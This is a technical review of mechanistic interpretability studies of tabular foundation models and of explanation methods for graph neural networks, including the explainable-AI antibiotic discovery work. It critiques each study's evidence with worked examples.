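Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined three of these models on 49 classification datasets. Judged by accuracy, the models are almost interchangeable:

| Model | Parameters | What one token represents | Accuracy |
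|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 7.2 million | A pair of columns in one row | 85.4% |
| Mitra | 75.7 million | One cell, with a separate slot for the row's label | 86.0% |
| TabICLv2 | 27.6 million | A whole row, after an initial stage | 86.4% |

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 chose the same label for 93% of the new rows, but Biloš and colleagues found that different rules reproduce the two models' predictions.

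### How the models read a table

TabPFNv2 and Mitra keep the columns separate in every layer and alternate between two kinds of attention. In row attention, a cell receives information from other rows in the same column, and in column attention, it receives information from other columns in the same row. TabICLv2 instead begins with a small network that compresses each row into one list of numbers. A 12-layer transformer, with about 95% of the model's parameters, then passes information between the rows.

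The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to find where each model computes the labels. In TabPFNv2, the probe was right 46.7% of the time at layer 8 and 78.0% at layer 9, counting from layer 0. TabICLv2 showed no such jump, and a probe could already predict 81.2% of labels from the input to its main transformer.

They also disabled parts of the models, which showed how much a result can depend on the probe. Without the last block of its initial column-reading network, TabICLv2's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 58.3%. The accuracy of the probe trained on the intact model fell to 55.5%, but a new probe trained on the damaged activations reached 75.2%. Most of the information about the labels had survived, but in a form the later layers could not use.

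### A vote over the labelled rows

At layer 9, TabPFNv2's row attention narrows abruptly to a handful of labelled rows. Biloš and colleagues found that they could approximate the model's predictions by treating the attention weights as votes. If $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to labelled row $i$, and $y_i$ is that row's label, the predicted probability of label $c$ is

$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} \alpha_i^{(h)},$$

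where $H$ is the number of heads, which is six in this model.

Suppose there is only one head and the table has three labelled rows:

| Labelled row | Label | Attention weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Repaid | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Second | Defaulted | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Third | Repaid | 0.1 | 0.33 |

"Defaulted" gets 0.7 of the vote and "repaid" gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the prediction is a default. If all rows had equal weight, "repaid" would win by two to one, and it would win for every other applicant too, because the weights would no longer depend on the applicant.

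The real model behaved similarly. When the researchers gave every labelled row equal weight at layer 9, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They report this for all 49 datasets, but an appendix gives the same figures as averages over ten. The figures probably come from the ten, since the model's normal accuracy on the 49 is 85.4%. Jain and Wallace could often change a text classifier's attention weights without changing its answer, so attention seems to matter more in this model.

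Across the 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's own. The correlation was higher when there were fewer possible labels, averaging 0.93 for two labels and 0.80 for ten. The vote's accuracy was 80.4%, five points below the model's, but the researchers had set a limit of three points for calling a rule faithful. They say Mitra does not fully meet this limit, since a similar vote falls 4.5 points short, yet TabPFNv2's average gap is larger. They defend the rule for TabPFNv2 on the grounds that 40 of the 49 datasets met the limits for both correlation and accuracy.

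The vote in layer 9 also depends on a lot of other computation in the model. On ten datasets, disabling the feed-forward part of any one layer reduced accuracy to about 42%. Some of the other computation produces a learned measure of similarity between rows, which the vote uses. The distance between two rows in the original table explained only 22% of the variation in layer 9's attention weights, while the distance between their activations at layer 8 explained 48%.

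### The nearest class average

The vote doesn't work for TabICLv2, whose attention never narrows to a few rows. The rule that Biloš and colleagues propose instead uses the activations of the final layer. It averages the activations $h_i$ of the $n_c$ labelled rows with label $c$, then gives a new row $h$ the label with the nearest average:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert.$$

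For example, suppose two rows labelled "repaid" have activations $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 4)$, and one labelled "defaulted" has $(6, 1)$. The averages are $(2, 4)$ for "repaid" and $(6, 1)$ for "defaulted". A new row at $(3, 3)$ is about 1.4 from the "repaid" average and 3.6 from the "defaulted" one, so the rule predicts "repaid".

This rule was right 85.4% of the time, one percentage point less than the full model. But a majority vote among the five nearest labelled rows was right 85.6% of the time, and a newly trained linear classifier 85.9%. These results show that rows with the same label form clusters by the last layer, but not that TabICLv2 calculates averages. The researchers chose the averaging rule partly because it requires no fitting. For the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers instead of labels, no simple rule they tried reproduced the predictions.

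TabICLv2's layers also compensate for one another, somewhat like the name-mover heads in GPT-2. Making attention uniform in the first or last layer alone reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points or less on average, while doing so in all 12 layers reduced it from 86.2% to 57.2%.

Both rules are much worse at reproducing the models' confidence than the models' labels. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, a standard measure of calibration, was about 4 percentage points for both models, but 20 for the vote and 46 for the class-average rule. A bank that sets interest rates by the probability of default could not use either rule in place of the model.

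### Swapping the rules between models

If the two models work differently, each model's rule should fail on the other model's activations. Biloš and colleagues applied several rules to the activations of all three models. The table gives the accuracy of each rule on each model.

| Model | Full model | Attention vote | Five nearest rows | Nearest class average | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
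| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

The class average lost 33 points on TabPFNv2, and the vote lost 40 on TabICLv2. A leaderboard would not have shown this difference. The result for Mitra is less clear, because the vote fit it best but the class average lost only nine points.

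Some of the 33 points may be due to the choice of layer. The researchers calculated TabPFNv2's class averages from its last layer, where even a trained probe was right only 60% of the time, compared with 78% at layer 9. When they repeated the test with the layer chosen separately for each dataset, the vote on TabICLv2 rose to 60.1%, but the class average on TabPFNv2 fell to 30.5%. The fall is odd because this procedure was meant to find the best layer.

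Biloš and colleagues call their rules "simple, falsifiable descriptions" of how the models behave, not claims about internal computation. This may understate the evidence for TabPFNv2, because the vote uses the model's own attention weights, and interfering with those weights had the effect expected from the vote. The evidence for TabICLv2 is weaker because it consists mainly of one rule matching the predictions and another failing to. The models organise their activations differently, but it is less certain that each one carries out the rule that fits it.

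### Attacks designed from the rules

The researchers also used the rules to predict how the models would fail. Changing the labels of the most influential rows should cause errors in a model that counts votes, so they flipped the labels of the most central 15% of labelled rows, meaning those closest to many others. They called this attack hub poisoning. A model that compares distances to class averages should become less accurate when those distances are distorted. To distort them, the researchers used a rank warp, which replaces each value in a column with its position in the order, so incomes of €20,000, €21,000 and €90,000 become 1, 2 and 3.

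They ran these attacks on 24 datasets, along with milder changes such as taking the cube root of every value. For comparison, they trained an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, on the same altered rows. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

| Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poisoning | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
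| Rank warp | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Cube root | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

Biloš and colleagues point out that hub poisoning and the rank warp hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than the ordinary network, and conclude that the rules explain these weaknesses. XGBoost's result casts doubt on this, because it lost more to hub poisoning than any of the foundation models, even though it neither takes a vote over similar rows nor compares class averages. The difference between TabPFNv2 and the ordinary network is also small, and their confidence intervals overlap.

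The rank warp is hard to interpret for another reason. The decision trees in XGBoost only check whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a change that preserves the order of the values should not affect them. The cube root had no effect, but the rank warp lowered XGBoost's score by 7.6 points. It must therefore have done more than preserve the order, perhaps because the labelled and new rows were ranked separately. The rank warp barely affected Mitra, which the researchers attribute to an early step that converts values to quantiles.

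A more useful result concerns column order, which should not affect predictions. When the researchers shuffled the columns, about 2% of TabPFNv2's predicted labels changed on average, and 22% changed in the worst dataset. They traced much of this to a matrix that marks each column's position. Setting the matrix to zero left average accuracy unchanged and stopped some reorderings from affecting predictions, but reorderings that split up the model's pairs of columns still affected them. SHAP would probably not reveal this flaw, because it scores individual columns and column order is not one of them.

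### The heads that combine columns

The vote depends on row attention. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied column attention in a newer model, TabPFN-2.5. The version they used predicts numbers and has 18 layers, with three column-attention heads in each. They tested it on two artificial tables, one where the answer was $y = ab + c$ and one where it was the square of the sum of 50 columns.

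For the first table, Gupta and colleagues ablated each head in turn. Removing head 2 in layer 0 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head. For the second table, the largest change was 0.074 standard deviations, from removing head 2 in layer 16. They suggest that the head with the most effect is in a later layer when the task is more complex.

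That reading is doubtful. Heads in different layers have separate parameters, so the two have little in common except their number. Head 2 in layer 0 was also nearly as important for the second table as for the first, with an effect of 0.066. Even the largest effects are less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The comparison between heads in the same layer is more convincing. The researchers measured how narrowly each head attends with normalised entropy,

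$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log F}\sum_{k=1}^{F} a_k \log a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the head's attention weight on token $k$ and $F$ is the number of tokens. It is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if every token gets the same. In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22 on the first table, but removing head 0 had almost no effect. As in GPT-2, the attention weights alone did not show what each head contributed.

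Activation patching gave less information when applied to whole layers than to single heads. After Gupta and colleagues altered the input, restoring any one layer recovered almost 100% of the original output. They see this as a sign that the information is widely distributed, but the result was all but guaranteed because later layers depend only on the restored activations. Biloš and colleagues also got full recovery from every TabPFNv2 layer they patched. When single heads were restored on the 50-column table, the best one recovered 13% of the difference, and some pushed the output further from the original.

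A model's tokens don't necessarily correspond to the table's columns. TabPFN-2.5 turns three columns into seven numbers and packs them into three tokens, but Gupta and colleagues name the tokens after the columns, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They report that removing the token labelled $c$ changed the prediction by only 1%, while removing either of the others changed it by almost 40%. Since column $c$ contributes as much variation to $y$ as the product $ab$ does, it seems more likely that the tokens don't match the columns than that the model ignores $c$.

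### Steering that does not transfer

Researchers can often change a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. Gupta and colleagues tried this with multiplication. They averaged the activations for $y = ab + c$, then subtracted the average for the same rows with $b$ set to zero, which leaves $y = c$. They added this difference at layer 0 for new rows, at strengths up to 10. It had no useful effect, and random directions had equally little effect.

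Versions of the direction calculated from two separate sets of rows were similar (cosine similarity 0.71), so it was not just noise. But the differences for individual rows mostly cancelled out when averaged, which made the direction about 300 times smaller. Gupta and colleagues argue that the model works out the relationship afresh from each table, so it has no fixed direction for "multiply".

An earlier study of TabPFNv2 fits this explanation. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave the model many tables of the form $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, each with different coefficients. A probe trained on activations from all the tables could not recover $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column to mark which coefficients applied, the probe succeeded. They suspect the probe was partly recognising the groups of rows rather than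 decoding the coefficients.

The same study suggests that the steering experiment may have intervened too early. For $z = ab + c$, the product $ab$ became easy to read only in the middle layers of TabPFNv2, but the experiment added the steering direction at layer 0 of that model's successor. Gupta and colleagues call their result preliminary because it covers one task and one way of finding a direction. If it holds more generally, a concept vector learned from one table probably won't work on another, and researchers would have to build a new one for each table.

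### From image models to table models

None of these studies tested the effect of changing the data while keeping the same kind of model. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, ten in this study, and then reconstructs the input from them. Roy and colleagues trained five designs three times each on four tables (income, credit default, bank marketing and wine quality) and one set of images, for a total of 75 networks.

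They measured causal effect by changing one of the ten numbers and seeing how much the reconstruction changed. If $D$ is the part of the network that reconstructs the input, $z$ the original list and $z_{d \to v}$ the list with entry $d$ set to $v$, the effect of entry $d$ is

$$\text{effect}(d) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert D(z_{d \to v}) - D(z)\rVert_1\right].$$

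Here $V$ is a set of 51 test values and $n$ is the number of outputs. If one change shifts four outputs by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, it contributes 0.1. The average effect was 0.113 on tables and 0.150 on images.

They also measured modularity, which is 1 if each of the ten numbers responds to only one group of input features, such as the columns about employment, and 0 if each responds equally to all groups. According to the abstract, modularity was about 50% lower on tables, but the averages in the text, 0.092 and 0.125, differ by about a quarter. One design, the β-VAE, had higher modularity on tables.

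Roy and colleagues conclude that findings about image models don't carry over reliably to tables. Their clearest example is the β-VAE, which limits how much information the ten numbers can carry. It worked tolerably on images, but on the income table its average causal effect was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for a standard autoencoder. The β-VAE alone accounts for about half of the overall gap in causal effect between tables and images.

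The β-VAE also reconstructed the tables badly. Across all 75 networks, causal effect had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error. A network that has learned little about its input has little for an intervention to change, so a low score may reflect poor training more than a different kind of circuit. The researchers reply that designs with similar errors still differ in their effects. That defends the comparison between designs, but not the one between tables and images. On the credit-default table, three designs had almost the same error as on images, which allows a rough check:

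| Design | Error, credit table | Error, images | Effect, credit table | Effect, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| FactorVAE | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.168 |

In these cases, the gap in causal effect between tables and images almost disappears. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how well the networks learned their data, although errors on standardised columns and on black-and-white pixels are not strictly comparable.

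The difference in modularity may also come from how closely the properties within each dataset are related. The only images tested were from dSprites, a synthetic set of simple shapes whose size, position and rotation vary independently. Columns in real tables are often related, as education and occupation are, so there is less reason for a network to process them separately. Real photographs also contain related properties, so modularity might be as low for them as for the tables. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their image results may apply only to dSprites. Testing photographs, along with an artificial table whose columns are independent, would show whether the data type affects modularity or only the relationships within the data do.

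## Graphs: finding the part of a molecule behind a prediction

A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Feature attribution can score each atom or bond, but chemists usually explain a molecule's behaviour by a substructure rather than a single atom. A substructure is a connected group of atoms that gives a family of compounds the same property. Many explanation methods for graphs therefore look for a small part of the input graph.

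In 2023, a team including Felix Wong and James Collins of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one of these methods to find a new class of antibiotics. The explanations in their study, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, led to compounds that a laboratory could test.

### Message passing

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node. For an atom, the list starts as a description of the atom, such as its element. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' lists and uses them to update its own, a process called message passing:

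$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \text{Update}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\; \text{Aggregate}\big\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list for node $v$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The aggregation is usually a sum, an average or a maximum, so the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. To predict a property of the whole molecule, the network pools all the atoms' lists and turns the result into a score.

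Suppose three atoms form a chain, A–B–C, and each has a single number. In every layer, each atom adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, and the final score is the sum of the three resulting numbers.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| After layer 2 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 39 |

A has no bond to C, but after two layers A's number includes information from C that passed through B. In a network with five layers, information can travel up to five bonds. Removing the bond between B and C changes what all three atoms contribute and lowers the final total from 39 to 16.

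### From 12 million compounds to one

*‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) describes how the team first tested compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which killed human liver, muscle or lung cells. The team then trained graph neural networks on each set of results and used them to score a much larger collection of compounds.

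| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested in the laboratory to provide training data | 39,312 |
| Scored by the trained networks | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Analysed for the substructure behind the score | 380 |
| Chosen for detailed study because they shared a promising substructure | 2 |
| Reported as effective in mice | 1 |

The filters kept compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and properties suited to a drug. Thousands of candidates remained, with no explanation for their scores. The team therefore looked for each candidate's rationale, a piece of the molecule that by itself accounts for a large fraction of the score.

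A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion possible subsets of bonds, so a program can't try them all. The team used Monte Carlo tree search, according to a later review, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used a similar search to choose its moves. For molecules, a move removes some atoms or bonds, and the search works roughly as follows:

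1. Start with the whole molecule.
2. Remove atoms and bonds step by step until only a small piece is left.
3. Give the piece to the network and record its score.
4. Start again, favouring removals that led to high scores but also trying some that are still largely unexplored.
5. After many rounds, keep the small pieces with high scores.

A common rule for step 4 is to choose the removal $a$ with the highest value of

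$$\bar s_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar s_a$ is the average score that followed this removal, $n_a$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of tries for all removals at this point, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose one removal has an average of 0.6 after eight tries and another scored 0.5 on its only try. With $c = 0.2$, their values are about 0.70 and 0.80, so the search tries the second one next.

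Laboratory tests on compounds from the group of 380 showed that the approach substantially increased the share of candidates that were active. The team then focused on a rationale shared by two compounds. Both worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*. One also reduced the amount of MRSA in two mouse models of infection.

These results show that the method led to real antibiotics, but they are weaker evidence that each rationale was faithful to the network. A compound can be active for reasons the network didn't capture, and the network may have used atoms outside the rationale. The rationales also didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, because the networks had no data on mechanisms. The team needed further experiments to find that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

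Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the study for *Nature*, thought the system might well have better odds of finding new classes of antibiotic than random screening. Her comparison covers the whole system, including the activity predictions and filters, not just the explanations.

The review calls the study a significant advance over the discovery of halicin, an antibacterial compound that Collins's laboratory had found with a graph neural network but without rationales. It cites halicin's low Tanimoto similarity to known antibiotics as evidence that the compound lacked an explanation. The similarity was about 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that two molecules share all the structural features compared. This shows that halicin was new, but not that its score could not be explained. The clearer advantage of a rationale is that it points to a family of related compounds instead of a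 single one.

### GNNExplainer's mask

A search has to run the network many times for each molecule. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes a different approach. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and uses gradient descent to find weights that preserve the prediction while removing as much of the graph as possible. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the usual objective as

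$$\min_{\Omega}\; \text{CE}\big(Y, \Phi(G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta\, H(\Omega),$$

$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\Big[\omega_{ij}\log\omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\Big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of edge weights $\omega_{ij}$, $G_\Omega$ is the graph with those weights, $\Phi$ is the network and $Y$ is the label it originally predicted. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the network confidently predicts that label from the masked graph. The second term penalises large masks. The third term is highest when the weights are 0.5, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The user sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

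This objective rewards confidence in the original label, which can distort the explanation. Suppose a one-layer network adds up contributions of +2, +1 and −1 from a node's three neighbours. The sum is 2, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it to a probability of 0.88 for the positive class. If the mask removes the third neighbour, the sum rises to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, and the loss, ignoring the two penalties, falls from 0.13 to 0.05. GNNExplainer therefore drops the third neighbour and reports a subgraph that omits the evidence against the prediction and supports it more strongly than the full graph does.

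He and colleagues proved that this happens for every network with one linear layer. The best mask keeps exactly the neighbours with positive contributions, whatever the size of those contributions. The +2 and the +1 both get a weight of 1, so the user can't tell which mattered more. The size penalty pushes the weight of a neighbour that contributes nothing close to 0, so it looks the same as the neighbour that contributed −1.

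This omission could matter to a chemist. If a molecule scores well despite one unhelpful group of atoms, that group is an obvious candidate for replacement. He and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, which is to run GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target. In the example, the second mask keeps only the −1:

| Neighbour's contribution | Mask for the predicted label | Mask for the opposite label | Difference |
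|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the two masks distinguishes edges that support the prediction, edges that count against it and irrelevant edges, but it still doesn't show that +2 is larger than +1.

### The sign of the edge gradient

For deeper networks, the relevant quantity is the edge gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an edge's weight changes. He and colleagues proved that the best weight for an edge is 1 if its gradient stays positive for every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient stays negative over that range. Computing all the edge gradients once and keeping the edges with positive gradients should then give nearly the same answer with much less computation.

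They tested this first on artificial graphs of 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network learned to predict whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks and the positive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.998. With a four-layer network and a harder task, the similarity was 0.847.

He and colleagues also trained three kinds of graph neural network, with one to five layers, on eight real datasets. They lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 to see whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients changed sign when the networks classified single nodes, such as papers in a citation network, but almost all did when the networks classified whole graphs, including molecules.

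The theorem's condition therefore fails for the kind of task in the antibiotic study. He and colleagues still found that GNNExplainer's explanations resembled the positive gradients in these tasks. They suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties may lead it to keep edges whose gradient is positive at full weight, even if the sign changes at lower weights. This explanation doesn't prove that the resemblance will hold for other molecules.

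The size of an edge gradient can also mislead. In the chain of three atoms, let $\omega$ be the weight of the bond between B and C. The total after two layers is

$$16 + 17\omega + 6\omega^2.$$

At $\omega = 1$, the gradient is 29, but removing the bond lowers the total by only 23. The two numbers differ because the network uses the bond in both layers, and the effects multiply.

The disagreement disappears if the bond has a separate weight in each layer. The gradient and the effect of removal are then both 16 for the first layer and both 13 for the second. He and colleagues proved that, with separate weights, the two always agree in a linear network, and found them very similar in the nonlinear four-layer network. A chemist can therefore use gradients to get a good estimate of a bond's contribution, but only for one layer at a time.

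### Eight methods and two million explanations

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) compares eight explanation methods, based on about two million explanations. The five datasets include citations between papers, links between GitHub users and film ratings. On each dataset, two kinds of network predicted properties of nodes and of edges. For every combination of task and dataset, each method explained the same 100 predictions.

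Their main measure, pertinence, tests whether an explanation ranks edges better than chance. The researchers delete edges in the order the explanation gives, starting with the most important, and record the network's output after each deletion. They then do the same in random order. If $C_{\text{del}}(k)$ and $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ are the two outputs after $k$ deletions, the score against one random order is

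$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[C_{\text{del}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big].$$

The score against one random order is the share of steps at which deleting edges in the explanation's order has damaged the prediction more than deleting them in the random order. The final score is the average over many random orders. The test stops after $K$ deletions, the number needed to change the prediction when following the explanation's order, up to a limit of 100, so it doesn't cover edges further down the ranking. For node features, the researchers replace values with those of a typical example from another class instead of deleting them.

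A random ranking should score about 0.5, but ties count as failures. Suppose the outputs are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 with the explanation's order and 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 with a random order. The explanation is better at two steps and ties at the other two, so it scores only 0.5. A result below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a method is worse than guessing, especially when a node has few features and ties are common.

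The table gives the average results for classifying nodes. The last column gives the number of edges the researchers had to delete before the predicted class changed, with the same limit of 100.

| Method | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, node features | Edges to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 |
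| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.58 | 39.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

GraphMask learns which messages between nodes it can remove. It and GNNExplainer, the other method designed for graphs, had the lowest scores for edges. The best methods were designed for other data types, which supports the idea that one method can work well for many kinds of input. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, where its score of 0.90 was close to the best.

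Nerini and colleagues attribute the two graph methods' weak results to noise from random perturbations, since these methods have no access to the inside of the model. That doesn't fit GNNExplainer well, because it trains its mask using gradients through the model. The result from He and colleagues suggests another reason. If GNNExplainer gives nearly every helpful edge a weight of 1, it can't rank those edges by importance, and pertinence is a test of ranking. This doesn't explain why it ranked node features so much better, though.

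Nerini and colleagues recommend input times gradient as the default. It takes up to 0.03 seconds per explanation, while integrated gradients takes about 100 times as long for a small improvement. GNNExplainer took 0.87 seconds on average to explain node classifications, and its explanations differed slightly when it was run twice on the same input.

Even the best method had to delete 37 edges on average to change a prediction. A reader would have to look at dozens of edges, far more than the single substructure the antibiotic researchers were looking for.

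The comparison also left out the methods most relevant to molecules. Nerini and colleagues required every method to have an open-source licence, handle all their tasks and score both edges and node features. This excluded SubgraphX, which, like the antibiotic search, uses Monte Carlo tree search to find subgraphs, in this case ones with a high Shapley value. It also excluded PGExplainer, which trains one model to produce masks for many inputs. None of the tasks involved predictions about whole graphs. The results are a good reason to try gradients first on a citation network, but they don't show whether gradients or a search would find the better substructure in a molecule.

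### Deleted edges and planted answers

Deleting edges can produce unnatural inputs, just as blacking out patches of a photograph does. This is probably a small problem for citation networks, which still look realistic with a citation missing, and a larger one for molecules. GNNExplainer's mask can create even less natural inputs, because during training it can give a bond a weight such as 0.4, which no bond in a real molecule has.

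The antibiotic search has this problem too, because it scores fragments as though they were complete compounds. The training data included compounds as light as 40 daltons, little more than the mass of three carbon atoms, so small molecules were not entirely new to the networks. But a fragment cut from a larger molecule may still differ from any small compound in the data.

Another kind of test avoids deletion by using artificial graphs with a known answer. For example, a researcher generates graphs in which a triangle determines the label, trains a network on them and checks whether the explanation highlights the triangle. Nerini and colleagues object that the network may have learned something else. If graphs with triangles also tend to have more edges, a network could predict the labels well by counting edges. A faithful explanation would then fail the test, while one that highlighted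 the triangle would pass despite being wrong about the network.

He and colleagues limited this risk in their harder task. Some nodes in a graph were infected, and the network had to give the length of the shortest path from an infected node to a target, which it did correctly every time on the test graph. They kept only targets with a single shortest path, so that there was one clear answer. They then used the layer-by-layer contributions to find the path through the network that mattered most. Their exact algorithm recovered the right path in 99.1% of cases, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation, and took about as long.

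But the path is only part of the evidence for the distance. To predict that the nearest infected node is three steps away, the network also needs evidence that no node one or two steps away is infected, which no single path can show.

### When the smallest explanation is unfaithful

Many methods prefer the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that such a subgraph can be completely unfaithful. They studied self-explainable networks, which select a subgraph and then make a prediction from that subgraph alone. Under ideal conditions, including perfect accuracy, training leads these networks to select the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, which they call a trivial explanation.

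They require a faithful explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if changes to the rest of the graph leave the prediction alone, and necessary if changes to the explanation itself alter the prediction. With $S$ for the degree of sufficiency and $N$ for the degree of necessity, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Faith} = \frac{2SN}{S+N}$$

The proof uses a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. For a triangle, the trivial explanation is any one of its three edges. That edge is sufficient, because the output is "yes" even if the other two are removed. But it isn't necessary, because deleting it leaves two edges, so the output is still "yes". $N$ and the overall score are therefore both 0.

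Two different rules can also have the same trivial explanation. Suppose another classifier answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. A single edge with its two end nodes satisfies this rule, so the trivial explanation for the triangle is again one edge. A stricter kind of explanation, called a prime implicant, must guarantee the answer however much of the original graph is added back. For the second rule, it needs two edges to reach all three nodes. However, prime implicants generally take a lot of computation to find and can be very large.

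Azzolin and colleagues also found a large group of tasks for which the smallest subgraph is a good choice. If the label depends only on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, the trivial explanation for a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. They cite the antibiotic study as a practical example. This supports searching for a substructure, provided that antibiotic activity depends only on whether a pattern is present. If it also depends on a property of the whole molecule, the guarantee no longer applies.

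Even for these tasks, the subgraph may not be necessary for a high score. A molecule could contain two copies of an active group, or two different groups that each produce a high score, so deleting one would change little. Similarly, removing GPT-2's name-mover heads changed little because backup heads compensated. A rationale is best read as one piece of the molecule that is enough for a high score, possibly one of several.

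Concept methods for graphs can have the same ambiguity. Some of them collect explanatory subgraphs from many individual predictions, group similar ones into concepts and combine the concepts into a rule for the whole class. Azzolin and colleagues proved that collecting explanations doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. For the two rules about edges, the trivial explanations are the same for every graph on which the classifiers agree, so someone who gathered all of them still couldn't tell which rule a classifier was using.

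They propose adding a second, readable model to handle properties other than the graph's structure, which leaves the self-explainable network free to look for patterns. On three artificial and five real datasets, this combination was at least as accurate as widely used self-explainable networks and could recover short rules.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test that needs neither deletions nor planted answers. They reason that if an explanation has found the real cause of a property, a network that relies on that cause should also work on unfamiliar data. The procedure is:

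1. Train an ordinary network on one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules.
2. Use an explanation method to identify the nodes that matter.
3. Train a new network on the same data, with a penalty on its gradients for all the other nodes, so that it learns to rely on the nodes identified.
4. Compare the two networks on the heavier molecules.

The explanation method's score is the relative improvement in accuracy $P$:

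$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

If the ordinary network is right 60% of the time on the heavier molecules and the guided one 66%, the score is 10%. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

They trained 11,200 networks to test the idea, using eight explanation methods and four types of graph neural network. Two datasets were artificial, with triangles or pentagons as the true cause. The other two contained 4,592 and 1,946 real molecules, which they divided by weight and three other chemical properties. They report that the scores remained stable across types of network and kinds of shift.

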